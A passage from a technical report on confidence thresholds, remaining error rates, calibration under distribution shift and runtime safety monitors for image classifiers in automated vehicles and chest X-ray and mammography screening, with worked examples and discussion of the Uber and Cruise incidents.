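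The "noise training" columns show results with the countermeasure Hein and colleagues proposed. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. For each one, the procedure searches for a small change that raises the network's top score as far as possible, then penalises that score. This cut the house numbers' contribution from 0.78 to 0.12 points without making the network less accurate on its own test images. It had almost no effect on the classrooms or the other photographs, which look more like the training images. The results on these photographs matter more, because a car is more likely to meet an unfamiliar vehicle than a picture of noise.

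*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network. Far enough from the training data, this class dominates the original ones, so none of them can receive an arbitrarily high score there. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues proved exists, but the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

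### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also add a detector that compares each input with the training data and triggers the fallback if the input looks too different. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, call this detector a supervisor. In their design, the supervisor switches the vehicle to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning.

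One study tested the simplest supervisor, a softmax threshold, on a network that correctly classified 91.9% of its own 10,000 test images. These images were mixed with 10,000 from another collection. An image from the network's own test set scored higher than one from the other collection in about 86% of comparisons, but errors remained even among the predictions with the highest scores. The result may be slightly too pessimistic because the test counted every prediction on the second collection as wrong, even though the two collections share some classes, such as certain animals and vehicles.

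Henriksson and colleagues also propose a useful measure, the coverage that remains once the threshold is high enough to restore the network's original accuracy on the mixed images. However, this coverage depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. The threshold must be much stricter for a test in which half the images are unfamiliar than for a road where one in 1,000 is.

To help meet an RER limit, a detector must catch the classifier's errors. Jaeger and colleagues object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers usually grade detectors on whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs instead. If a network correctly reads a snow-covered stop sign, a detector that rejects the sign gets credit in such a test, although it has only caused an unnecessary fallback. A detector also gets credit for accepting a familiar sign that the network misreads, which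 lets a confident error through. The developer should plot RAR against RER with and without the detector, on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector is worth adding if it lowers RER at the same RAR.

### Conditions that worsen gradually

Rain, a dirty lens or a different hospital's scanner changes the images but not the set of possible classes. Accuracy falls, and the fallback can compensate only if the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions falls too.

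Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how far confidence scores differ from accuracy. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the intensity rose. The table shows the expected calibration error on photographs in ten classes.

| Method | Lower quartile of the 80 versions | Median | Upper quartile |
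|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

In the mildest quarter of the versions, temperature scaling did as well as the ensemble or better. In the worst quarter, its error was at least 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. A developer who tested only on clean images would have seen no reason to use ten networks. Ovadia and colleagues also tested single networks with twice as many filters, which did no better than the smaller ones under medium to strong distortion. This weakens the case for replacing an ensemble with one larger network if the conditions of use are likely to change.

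Newer models can become better calibrated as distortion increases, at least on web photographs. In three recent, underconfident networks tested by Hekler and colleagues, distortion raised scores relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. On a newly collected version of the same test set, the calibration error of these networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Recalibrating on clean images could undo this advantage. At the strongest distortion, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of one recent network, EVA, by 0.034.

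The advantage disappeared on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the recent networks on skin images and added distortions such as black corners or written characters, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, as it had in older networks. They think the recent networks were robust on web photographs because they had trained on huge numbers of similar pictures, which a clinic does not have.

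Even on web photographs, RER may improve less than expected from the calibration figures. A developer picks the threshold from the curve of RAR against RER, so an underconfident network gets a lower threshold. Its low scores then provide no extra protection when conditions get worse.

Recalibrating on clean data has not solved the problem for other large pretrained models either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the last stage of the network with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

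The practical countermeasure is a stress test that covers every condition in the operational design domain and reports RER for each. Suppose a car's classifier has an overall limit of 0.5%:

| Condition | Share of inputs | RER in that condition | Contribution to overall RER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Rain | 20% | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| Night | 8% | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 2% | 6.0% | 0.12% |
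| All | 100% | | 0.39% |

The classifier passes, but in a winter month when fog makes up 5% of the inputs and clear days 67%, the overall RER rises to about 0.57% and exceeds the limit, even though the classifier's performance in each condition is unchanged. If the car treats every prediction in fog as uncertain, the overall RER for the original mix falls to 0.27%, but coverage drops by up to two percentage points. Artificial fog is useful for finding such weaknesses, but the figures in the safety case should come from data recorded in real fog, since the two may affect the network differently.

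### Groups that the average hides

Declining uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network that detects pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat effusion with a chest tube, so the network can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have an effusion but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

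Jones and colleagues divided five datasets into groups like these and raised the threshold. Average accuracy on the accepted predictions rose on all five datasets, but the worst group gained much less or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results. The softmax threshold did worse for the weakest groups than a hypothetical system that made the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random.

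To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero and keeps those with large positive or negative margins. If most of a group's margins are negative, more of the remaining predictions are wrong than right. For example, if the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, 31% of the predictions are right without a threshold, but only 18% of the accepted ones are right with a threshold of 1.

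The group's RER still falls in this example, from 69% to 31%, but far more slowly than in other groups. The following invented results for an effusion classifier with an overall RER limit of 0.5% show the effect:

| Patients | X-rays | All errors | Confident errors | Error rate | RER within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effusion | 8,000 | 320 | 16 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Effusion with a chest tube | 1,500 | 75 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
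| Effusion without a chest tube | 500 | 100 | 25 | 20% | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 495 | 44 | 4.95% | 0.44% |

The classifier passes overall, but it is confidently wrong about one in 20 patients with effusion, the group that most needs a diagnosis. These patients had five times the error rate of patients without effusion before the confidence threshold was applied, and they have 25 times the RER afterwards.

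Setting a limit for each important group would reveal this failure, but it requires more data. Even if the classifier had made no confident errors on the 500 patients without a tube, the test could not show an RER of at most 0.5% for them at the 95% level, because that takes 598 patients. Since these patients account for 5% of all X-rays, finding 598 of them would take about 12,000 X-rays.

The developer can't set a higher threshold for this group alone, because that would require knowing who has an effusion before the system diagnoses it. The developer could set a higher threshold for every X-ray without a visible tube, but that would also send more healthy patients to a doctor.

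Jones and colleagues had more success with a different training method, which minimises the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst instead of the average loss. Groups then had similar accuracy before any threshold was applied, and raising the threshold consistently improved accuracy on the worst group too. The method needs to know each training example's group, so it can't protect a group that nobody has labelled.

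### Shared mistakes and missing classes

An ensemble can't catch a mistake that all its members make with high scores, and adding more members of the same kind may not help. Such mistakes would be very rare if the members' errors were independent, but the members learn from the same images and labels, so they can all learn to identify a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it.

The developer can measure the problem by counting the test inputs on which every member is confidently wrong with the same answer. If these make up 0.2% of all inputs, the ensemble's RER at that threshold is at least 0.2%, and meeting a limit of 0.1% would require a higher threshold or better members. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks and that going up to 50 added little, though they did not count these shared errors. Members with different training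 data or a different type of sensor may share fewer mistakes, and the developer can check this with the same count.

All members of an ensemble also share the same list of classes, so if an object belongs to none of them, every possible answer is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix that included 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct. The exact figure depends on how many unlisted bacteria are in the mix, but a selective risk above 35% is far too high for any automatic diagnosis.

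Here the developer needs to list what the system might plausibly encounter, add classes for the common items, and use the rest to test a detector. An "other" class can help if its training examples are varied. The test should include inputs that resemble the classifier's classes, since Hein and colleagues' noise training worked on house numbers but not on related photographs.

### Tracking RER after release

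No acceptance test can cover every later change. Burton and Herd conclude in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that developers have to keep refining the safety argument after deployment. This is difficult for RER because a confident error triggers no fallback and may therefore leave no record of the error.

In a clinic, the doctor labels the cases that the classifier declines. These labels can't be used to calculate the RER, since by definition none of the declined cases is a confident error, but they can help detect a possible drop in reliability. If the threshold is 0.95 and the share of wrong predictions among those scored between 0.90 and 0.95 rises from 2% to 6%, predictions just above the threshold have probably become less reliable too. An unexplained rise in coverage is also a warning sign, because the network may have become more confident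 without becoming more accurate.

Measuring RER requires labels for the predictions the classifier is certain about. The simplest way to get them is to send a random sample to a doctor who does not see the classifier's answer. Multiplying the share of errors in the sample by the coverage gives an estimate of RER. A small audit can detect a serious failure but can miss a modest one. The hospital in the earlier example takes 100,000 X-rays a year, signs off 20,000 of them automatically and tolerates ten missed critical findings. If it rechecked 400 of the signed-off X-rays and found no miss, it would know only that the RER is below about 0.15%, which is 15 times its limit. To show that the limit still holds, it would have to recheck 5,990 X-rays, or 30% of all those signed off, and find no miss.

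The hospital can find more errors with the same effort by rechecking predictions more often where errors are likely, such as on X-rays from a new scanner. It then has to weight each error by how rarely it rechecks that kind of X-ray, or the estimate will be biased. For example, if it rechecks one in ten X-rays of a given kind, each error it finds among them counts as ten.

Some true labels arrive only months after an X-ray, when the patient returns with symptoms. The hospital should count each miss in the month of the X-ray, not of its discovery, so that it dates any deterioration correctly. Recent months will still look better than they are, because some of their misses have not yet been discovered. If half of all misses are discovered within six months, four known misses among X-rays taken six months ago suggest about eight in total. Even old counts will be too low, because some patients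 go elsewhere or never return. In a car, a true label may never arrive unless the car saves a sample of its images and someone labels them.

Changes in the inputs can be detected sooner because this needs no new labels. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) extend SafeML, which collects a batch of inputs in use and measures how far their statistical distribution is from that of the training data. They built labelled batches with known error rates from distorted traffic-sign images and fitted a curve that converts this distance into an expected error rate. The estimate includes errors at every confidence score, so it is not an RER. It also applies to a whole batch, so a few dangerous images could go unnoticed among many ordinary ones. Farhad and colleagues set the expected error to zero when the distance is below the smallest value seen in development,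 although a classifier also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. The method is better suited to deciding when to collect more labels than to showing that the limit still holds.

### When to change the threshold or withdraw the classifier

The developer should decide before release what will trigger action, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards. At exactly its permitted rate, the hospital's classifier would miss an average of 2.5 critical findings a quarter. If every miss were discovered, the count would reach seven in only 1.4% of quarters at that rate, so seven misses are strong evidence that the true rate is too high. But even if the true rate were three times the permitted one, the count would reach seven in only 62% of quarters. A trigger of five would catch problems sooner but raise a false alarm in 11% of quarters. Since a false alarm requires only some extra readings,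 five is a sensible point at which to start an investigation. The triggers have to be lower if some misses stay hidden. If only half are known at the time of the review, five known misses are about as unlikely as seven were when every miss was known.

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| New scanner, new patient group or retrained network | Send the affected cases to a doctor until the classifier passes a new acceptance test |
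| Unexplained change in coverage, or inputs unlike the training data | Recheck a larger sample of certain predictions |
| Five or six known misses in a quarter | Investigate, and compare the scores of the misses with the threshold |
| Seven or more known misses in a quarter | Stop automatic sign-off until new data show that the classifier meets its limits |

Raising the threshold helps only if the new errors score lower than most correct predictions. If the threshold is 0.95 and the errors scored 0.95 to 0.96, raising it to 0.97 may exclude them while losing few correct predictions. If they scored 0.999, a threshold high enough to exclude them might exclude almost every other prediction too. The developer can check by plotting RAR against RER on newly labelled inputs. If a threshold meets both limits, the developer needs to confirm it on separate inputs before using it. Otherwise, the developer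 has to retrain the classifier, restrict it to conditions in which it still passes, or withdraw it.

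## Handling uncertain predictions in an automated vehicle

When a prediction's confidence is below the threshold, an automated vehicle can wait for more frames, rely on another sensor, slow down, stop, or hand control to a driver. Each response takes time, and some can cause a crash. A low remaining error rate (RER) therefore makes a car safer only if the car also responds safely to uncertain predictions.

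### The choices below the threshold

At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 23 metres. If it first waits for ten more frames from a camera that delivers ten a second, it travels another 14 metres, so it can wait only if it detected the object at least 37 metres away. Slowing down gives it more time, because at 30 km/h the same car stops in 10 metres.

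A second sensor can check only some predictions. Lidar measures distance, so it can confirm that something is in the lane, but it can't read the number on a speed limit sign. For signs, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) suggests querying GPS data, which would let the car compare the sign with a map.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the vehicle and where it is. Khokhar and colleagues note that a train can stop after repeated rejected predictions but an aircraft can't. A car can usually stop on a quiet street, but stopping in a motorway lane leaves it in the path of fast traffic.

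Handing control to the driver is too slow a response to a single unclear object. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time. A handover suits lasting conditions that the car can detect in advance, such as fog.

### The safety envelope

In the safety envelope that Henne and colleagues describe, a monitor switches from the network to a verified safety path when a prediction is uncertain. That path must not depend on the uncertain classification. For example, if the network can't distinguish a pedestrian from a static object in the lane, a simple controller can brake for anything lidar detects there. The controller's fixed rules make it much easier to verify than a network. If the network can't determine whether a sign reads 30 or 60,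 the safety path can assume 30.

The monitor also has to switch in time. In the example above, if an object's classification is still uncertain at 23 metres, the monitor must trigger the brakes at once, and a sensible design would add a margin. Because a late prediction is as bad as none, one of the designs that Khokhar and colleagues describe, a watchdog timer, rejects a prediction if the network takes unusually long to produce it.

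The safety path can be less drastic than an emergency stop. *Taming Silent Failures* distinguishes three responses: a "fail-degraded" car slows down, keeps a larger gap and alerts the driver; a "fail-operational" car switches to a backup component; and a "fail-safe" car makes a controlled stop. Developers can use the milder responses for distant or less dangerous objects.

### The price of needless braking

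Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, distinguish a network error from a failure of the whole vehicle, such as unnecessary braking. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind, so the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) partly measures safety.

Classifiers A and B from the earlier example show how much this can matter. On 10,000 inputs, A made 30 confident errors and triggered the fallback 970 times, while B made 210 and triggered it 290 times. Let $h$ be the average harm from a confident error and $b$ the average harm from triggering the fallback. A is the safer choice only if

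$$30h + 970b < 210h + 290b,$$

which means that $b$ must be less than about $0.26h$. If the fallback is a slight reduction in speed, $b$ is probably far below that. If it is an emergency stop in dense motorway traffic, $b$ could be high enough to make B safer, despite its sevenfold RER. The developer can change this result without touching the classifier, by choosing a gentler response.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

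In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that cover both sides of this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the performance the system loses because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, every error counts equally. An input costs one unit of safety if the prediction is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and one unit of availability if the prediction is right and the monitor rejects it. If the monitor is a confidence threshold, the three measures follow directly from the four outcomes:

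| Measure | In terms of RER and RAR | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Error rate − RER | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Residual hazard | RER | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Availability cost | Accuracy − RAR | 7% | 2% |

The general definitions are more useful because they can be used to score what happens to the car. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and in 53 runs the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, glare, noise and other defects. A monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

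| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looked excellent on single images, but over whole drives it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Much of this loss arose because the simulation ended the drive at any alarm and counted all later frames as lost. A real car could resume after a few seconds. But the simulation also favored the monitor, because it let the car stop instantly and counted only collisions with the pedestrian, which ruled out rear-end collisions. The accident figures are also rough, because 15% of 53 runs is only eight accidents.

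Rejecting a correct prediction can also cause harm directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that choose an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on single candidates, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone landed. On some images the latter gain was negative because the monitor had rejected good sites.

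Adding monitors catches more errors but reduces availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a detector for camera-based aircraft landing that made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the error sources, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If that figure means the monitors also rejected correct predictions on about 30% of all images, RER fell from 20% to about 10% and RAR fell from 80% to about 50%.

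### Fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier "fail-controlled" if it has added components that reject suspected misclassifications. Their residual misclassification probability is RER, their accuracy after rejection is RAR, and one minus their rejection probability is coverage. They describe nine designs, which check the input, the output or the computing time, or combine several classifiers.

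Most of these designs were tested, though not on driving data. The image tests used flowers, faces and food, and about a fifth of the test images were altered to be unfamiliar. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Network and check | RER | RAR | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, input check | 18.1% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| DenseNet, softmax threshold of 0.8 | 5.1% | 62.2% | 32.7% |
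| Inception, softmax threshold of 0.8 | 6.5% | 65.6% | 27.9% |
| Inception, threshold and input check | 6.4% | 63.8% | 29.7% |

Adding an input check to the threshold hardly changed RER and lowered RAR by nearly two percentage points. The input check worked far better on some tabular data, such as records from a metro train's equipment, where it cut one classifier's RER from 12.6% to almost zero and rejected hardly any correct predictions. A developer therefore needs to measure both rates to know whether a second check is worthwhile.

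A design called recovery blocks runs several classifiers in sequence until one accepts its own prediction, much as a car might turn to another sensor. Khokhar and colleagues built one version whose last classifier always gave a prediction, which reduced rejections. On three tabular datasets, this version rejected none of the unfamiliar inputs, while the version without that last classifier rejected between 48% and 98% of them. A car's sequence of backups should therefore end in a safe action rather than a forced guess.

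### Combining successive frames

A car that waits for more frames has to combine their predictions and scores into a single prediction and score. Suppose three frames of a sign have error probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. Multiplying them gives 0.001, taking the lowest gives 0.05, and taking the highest gives 0.20. Multiplying assumes that frames fail independently, which they usually don't, and taking the highest discards the benefit of seeing the sign three times.

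Groß and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, instead learn the combined error probability from data. Their "timeseries-aware uncertainty wrapper" treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

1. For each frame, the wrapper records the predicted class and conditions such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and estimates the probability of an error.
2. It stores these results until the tracking software reports a different sign.
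3. The class with the most votes so far becomes the prediction. If classes tie, the latest frame decides.
4. A decision tree sorts the case into a group, based on the conditions and four facts about the series: the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames, the number of different classes predicted, and the summed certainty of the frames that agree.
5. The wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate of that group, which the developer has calculated from separate calibration data at a 99.9% statistical confidence level.

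The test of voting used ten successive frames from each traffic-sign series described earlier. Single frames had an error rate of 7.89%. Voting reduced this to 5.57% on average over all ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth. Some of the improvement by the tenth step comes from the sign looking larger as the car approaches, which also makes single frames easier to classify.

Multiplying the probabilities made the estimates highly overconfident, and taking the highest made them too cautious. The wrapper had the lowest Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, at 0.0356, compared with 0.0481 for taking the lowest value and 0.0490 for multiplying. Two of the four facts, the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty, were enough to reach that score.

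For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%. If a car acted only on those cases, its RER would be at most

$$0.659 \times 0.0072 \approx 0.47\%.$$

This would meet the 0.5% RER limit in the earlier sample specification but fall well short of the 85% minimum RAR, because a third of cases would go to the fallback. The guarantee's true confidence level is also below 99.9% if the calculation treated every calibration image as independent, because the images came from only 392 original series, each repeated in 28 weather settings.

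### Objects that the detector misses

Voting and wrappers can't help with objects the detector misses, because these have no score and trigger no fallback. An RER calculated from the detector's outputs also leaves them out. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses 40 and gives two of the other 960 a wrong label with high confidence. The rate is 0.2% of detections, but 4.2% of pedestrians if each miss counts as a confident error. A specification for a detector should include misses in the rate.

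Raising a classifier's confidence threshold sends more cases to the fallback. But many detectors discard detections below their threshold, so raising it makes the car treat more pedestrians as empty road.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) therefore look for an upper bound on the detector's confidence threshold. They count clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres as safety-critical, because their simplified calculation gives that distance for emergency braking from 30 km/h. Pedestrians this close are at least 190 pixels tall in the camera images. The upper bound is the highest threshold at which the detector misses the fewest of these pedestrians, ideally none. Lowering the threshold further makes these pedestrians no safer and produces more false detections.

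They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and tested them on street scenes with 348 such pedestrians. Seven of the 44 still missed one at a threshold of 0.01, the lowest they used. Those pedestrians effectively had no score, so the detectors would have missed them at any threshold. The upper bound varied greatly even between detectors of the same design, so a developer has to determine it again after every training run.

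A low threshold also produces "ghost" detections, which are unrelated to any pedestrian. The best detector by this measure produced 0.48 per image at its upper bound. At ten images a second, that is about five ghost detections a second, too many for a car to brake for each one. A detector therefore needs two thresholds. The car would brake for detections above the higher one, ignore those below the lower one, and treat anything in between as uncertain, for example by slowing down and waiting for more frames.

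A detector may still miss pedestrians at a threshold that produced no misses in testing. Even if the developer had fixed the threshold in advance, detecting all 348 pedestrians would show only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.86%. Feifel and colleagues chose each threshold on the same images they used to count misses, which makes the result look better than it would on new images.

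A monitor that follows objects over time can catch some missed detections. The one in *Taming Silent Failures* required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenarios, the network broke this rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one case, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because it had already been tracking that pedestrian, and it could not have done so for one the network had never detected.

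In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes an extra rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". That rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true labels are known, but a car on the road would need another sensor or a second classifier to check it.

### Two incidents on the road

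In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to a 2019 US National Transportation Safety Board report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle, switching several times. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

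A limit on RER could have exposed the labelling fault, but only if the test data had included enough people crossing away from crosswalks. Test data based on the same assumption as the software would have left them out. It is also unclear whether the software made these errors with high confidence, because the NTSB published the sequence of labels but not their scores.

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and the Fraunhofer wrapper uses the number of different classes as one of its four facts. By 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software had used all three labels. The car was then about 50 metres away, travelling at about 20 metres a second. Under the braking assumptions above, it would have stopped in about 43 metres.

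Uber's software also had a fault that no test of the classifier would have found. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had weakened the fallback with this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, which is another reason to set a minimum RAR. The human operator, the final safeguard, was looking away from the road for much of the time before the crash.

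In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. According to Cruise's recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over, a common fallback, instead of staying where it was, and harmed her further by dragging her forward.

An RER limit on the network that recognises pedestrians would not have covered this mistake, because a different part of the software made it. The developer could set a separate limit for classifying collisions, but showing an RER of at most 0.1% at the 95% level would take 2,995 independent collisions without a confident error. Almost all of these would have to be simulated. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the car stationary after any collision with a person until a remote operator has confirmed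 that nobody is underneath it.

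## Deciding which medical cases a classifier may settle alone

In a clinic, the classifier settles the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and a doctor reads the rest. Unlike needless braking in a car, sending a normal X-ray to a radiologist only takes some time, so a hospital can set the threshold very high and still save work. The remaining error rate (RER) then measures how often patients get a wrong result that no doctor has checked.

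### Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays

For chest X-rays, the usual proposal is to let the software settle only normal cases. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested this on 1,529 adults who had X-rays at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Three chest radiologists labelled the X-rays. A commercial tool, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies as Oxipit's ChestLink, classified 130 of them as normal with high confidence. The radiologists had labelled 120 of those normal and ten abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

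The tool made ten confident errors among 1,529 patients, an RER of 0.65%, at a coverage of 8.5%. Its selective risk was 7.7%, so one in 13 automatic reports would have been wrong. Plesner and colleagues report the same ten errors as a sensitivity of 99.1%, which sounds far better. Sensitivity is that high because the tool withheld a normal report from 1,090 of the 1,100 patients with abnormal X-rays.

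Selective risk was high mainly because 72% of these patients had abnormal X-rays. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review about screening, the published share of abnormal chest X-rays ranges from 1% to 20%. If 10% were abnormal and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would settle 25% of cases with an RER of 0.09% and a selective risk of 0.36%. A hospital therefore can't adopt another hospital's rates without adjusting them for its own patients.

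The same group then studied how strict the threshold should be. For *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), they adapted a commercial tool to estimate the probability that each of 1,961 X-rays showed a remarkable finding. Two chest radiologists had labelled 1,231 of the X-rays as remarkable. *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* covers 14,057 outpatients, about 71% of whom had no disease requiring action. The rates below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

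| Study and setting | Coverage | RER | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | 8.5% | 0.65% | 7.7% |
| Danish hospitals, 2024, sensitivity 99.9% | 9.2% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Danish hospitals, 2024, sensitivity 99.0% | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Danish hospitals, 2024, sensitivity 98.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| 14,057 outpatients | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 98.0% more than doubled the coverage but raised the number of confident errors from about one to about 25. The Danish researchers chose these thresholds on the same X-rays they used to count the errors, so new X-rays would probably give somewhat worse results.

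The tool made one error at the strictest setting, which the researchers classed as critical. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a faintly visible rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman that the tool missed at every threshold. The radiologist's report had also missed it.

Among the 14,057 outpatients, the software missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases and missed no critical findings. This is the strongest of these results, but at the 95% statistical confidence level it shows only that the rate of critical misses is below about 0.02%, which is twice the 0.01% limit in the earlier X-ray example. The 2023 study had one critical miss among 1,529 patients, which shows only that the rate is below 0.31% at the same level.

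Smaller local tests can show even less. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a tool called qXR on 522 X-rays from an English hospital trust. The study's main measure was negative predictive value, the share of normal results that are right, which equals one minus selective risk. Only 64 of the X-rays were abnormal, so even a tool that recognised all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 4.6%.

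### Two thresholds in breast screening

Signing off normal images saves work but can't find cancers that doctors would have missed. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second threshold. Its network gives each mammography exam a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show cancer. The software treats exams below the lower threshold as normal. Exams above the upper threshold trigger a "safety net", a warning that the radiologist may have overlooked a cancer. The radiologist decides the exams in between without seeing the software's output.

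They developed the network on German screening exams and set both thresholds on separate validation data. Then they simulated the system on 82,851 exams from two screening sites whose data they had not used before. On its own, the software found 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist. With the thresholds in their main example, the software and radiologist together found 89.8%, cut false alarms slightly, and correctly signed off 63.0% of exams.

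The lower threshold controls how much work the system saves. The table shows results at the two new sites with the upper threshold fixed at a stricter setting.

| Cancers above the lower threshold in validation | Exams correctly signed off | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
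| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |

Moving from the first row to the fourth saves many more readings but lowers sensitivity by 2.8 percentage points, which means missing about 78 more of the 2,793 cancers in the test.

The published results combine the software's decisions with the radiologists', so RER can only be estimated. In the main example, 3% of cancers in the validation data scored below the lower threshold. If the same share did so in practice, and six in 1,000 women had a cancer that screening could find, the software would wrongly clear about 0.018% of all women screened. The selective risk would be about 0.03%, or one in 3,500 normal results.

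The upper threshold adds a different kind of confident error, the false alarm. In validation, it flagged about 2% of healthy women, roughly 100 times the estimated rate of missed cancers. A single RER for both kinds of error would consist almost entirely of false alarms, so each kind needs its own limit.

Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result, including wrong ones. They propose that in practice the radiologist would see a prefilled normal report or a warning and make the final decision. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

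### Learning when the doctor is more reliable

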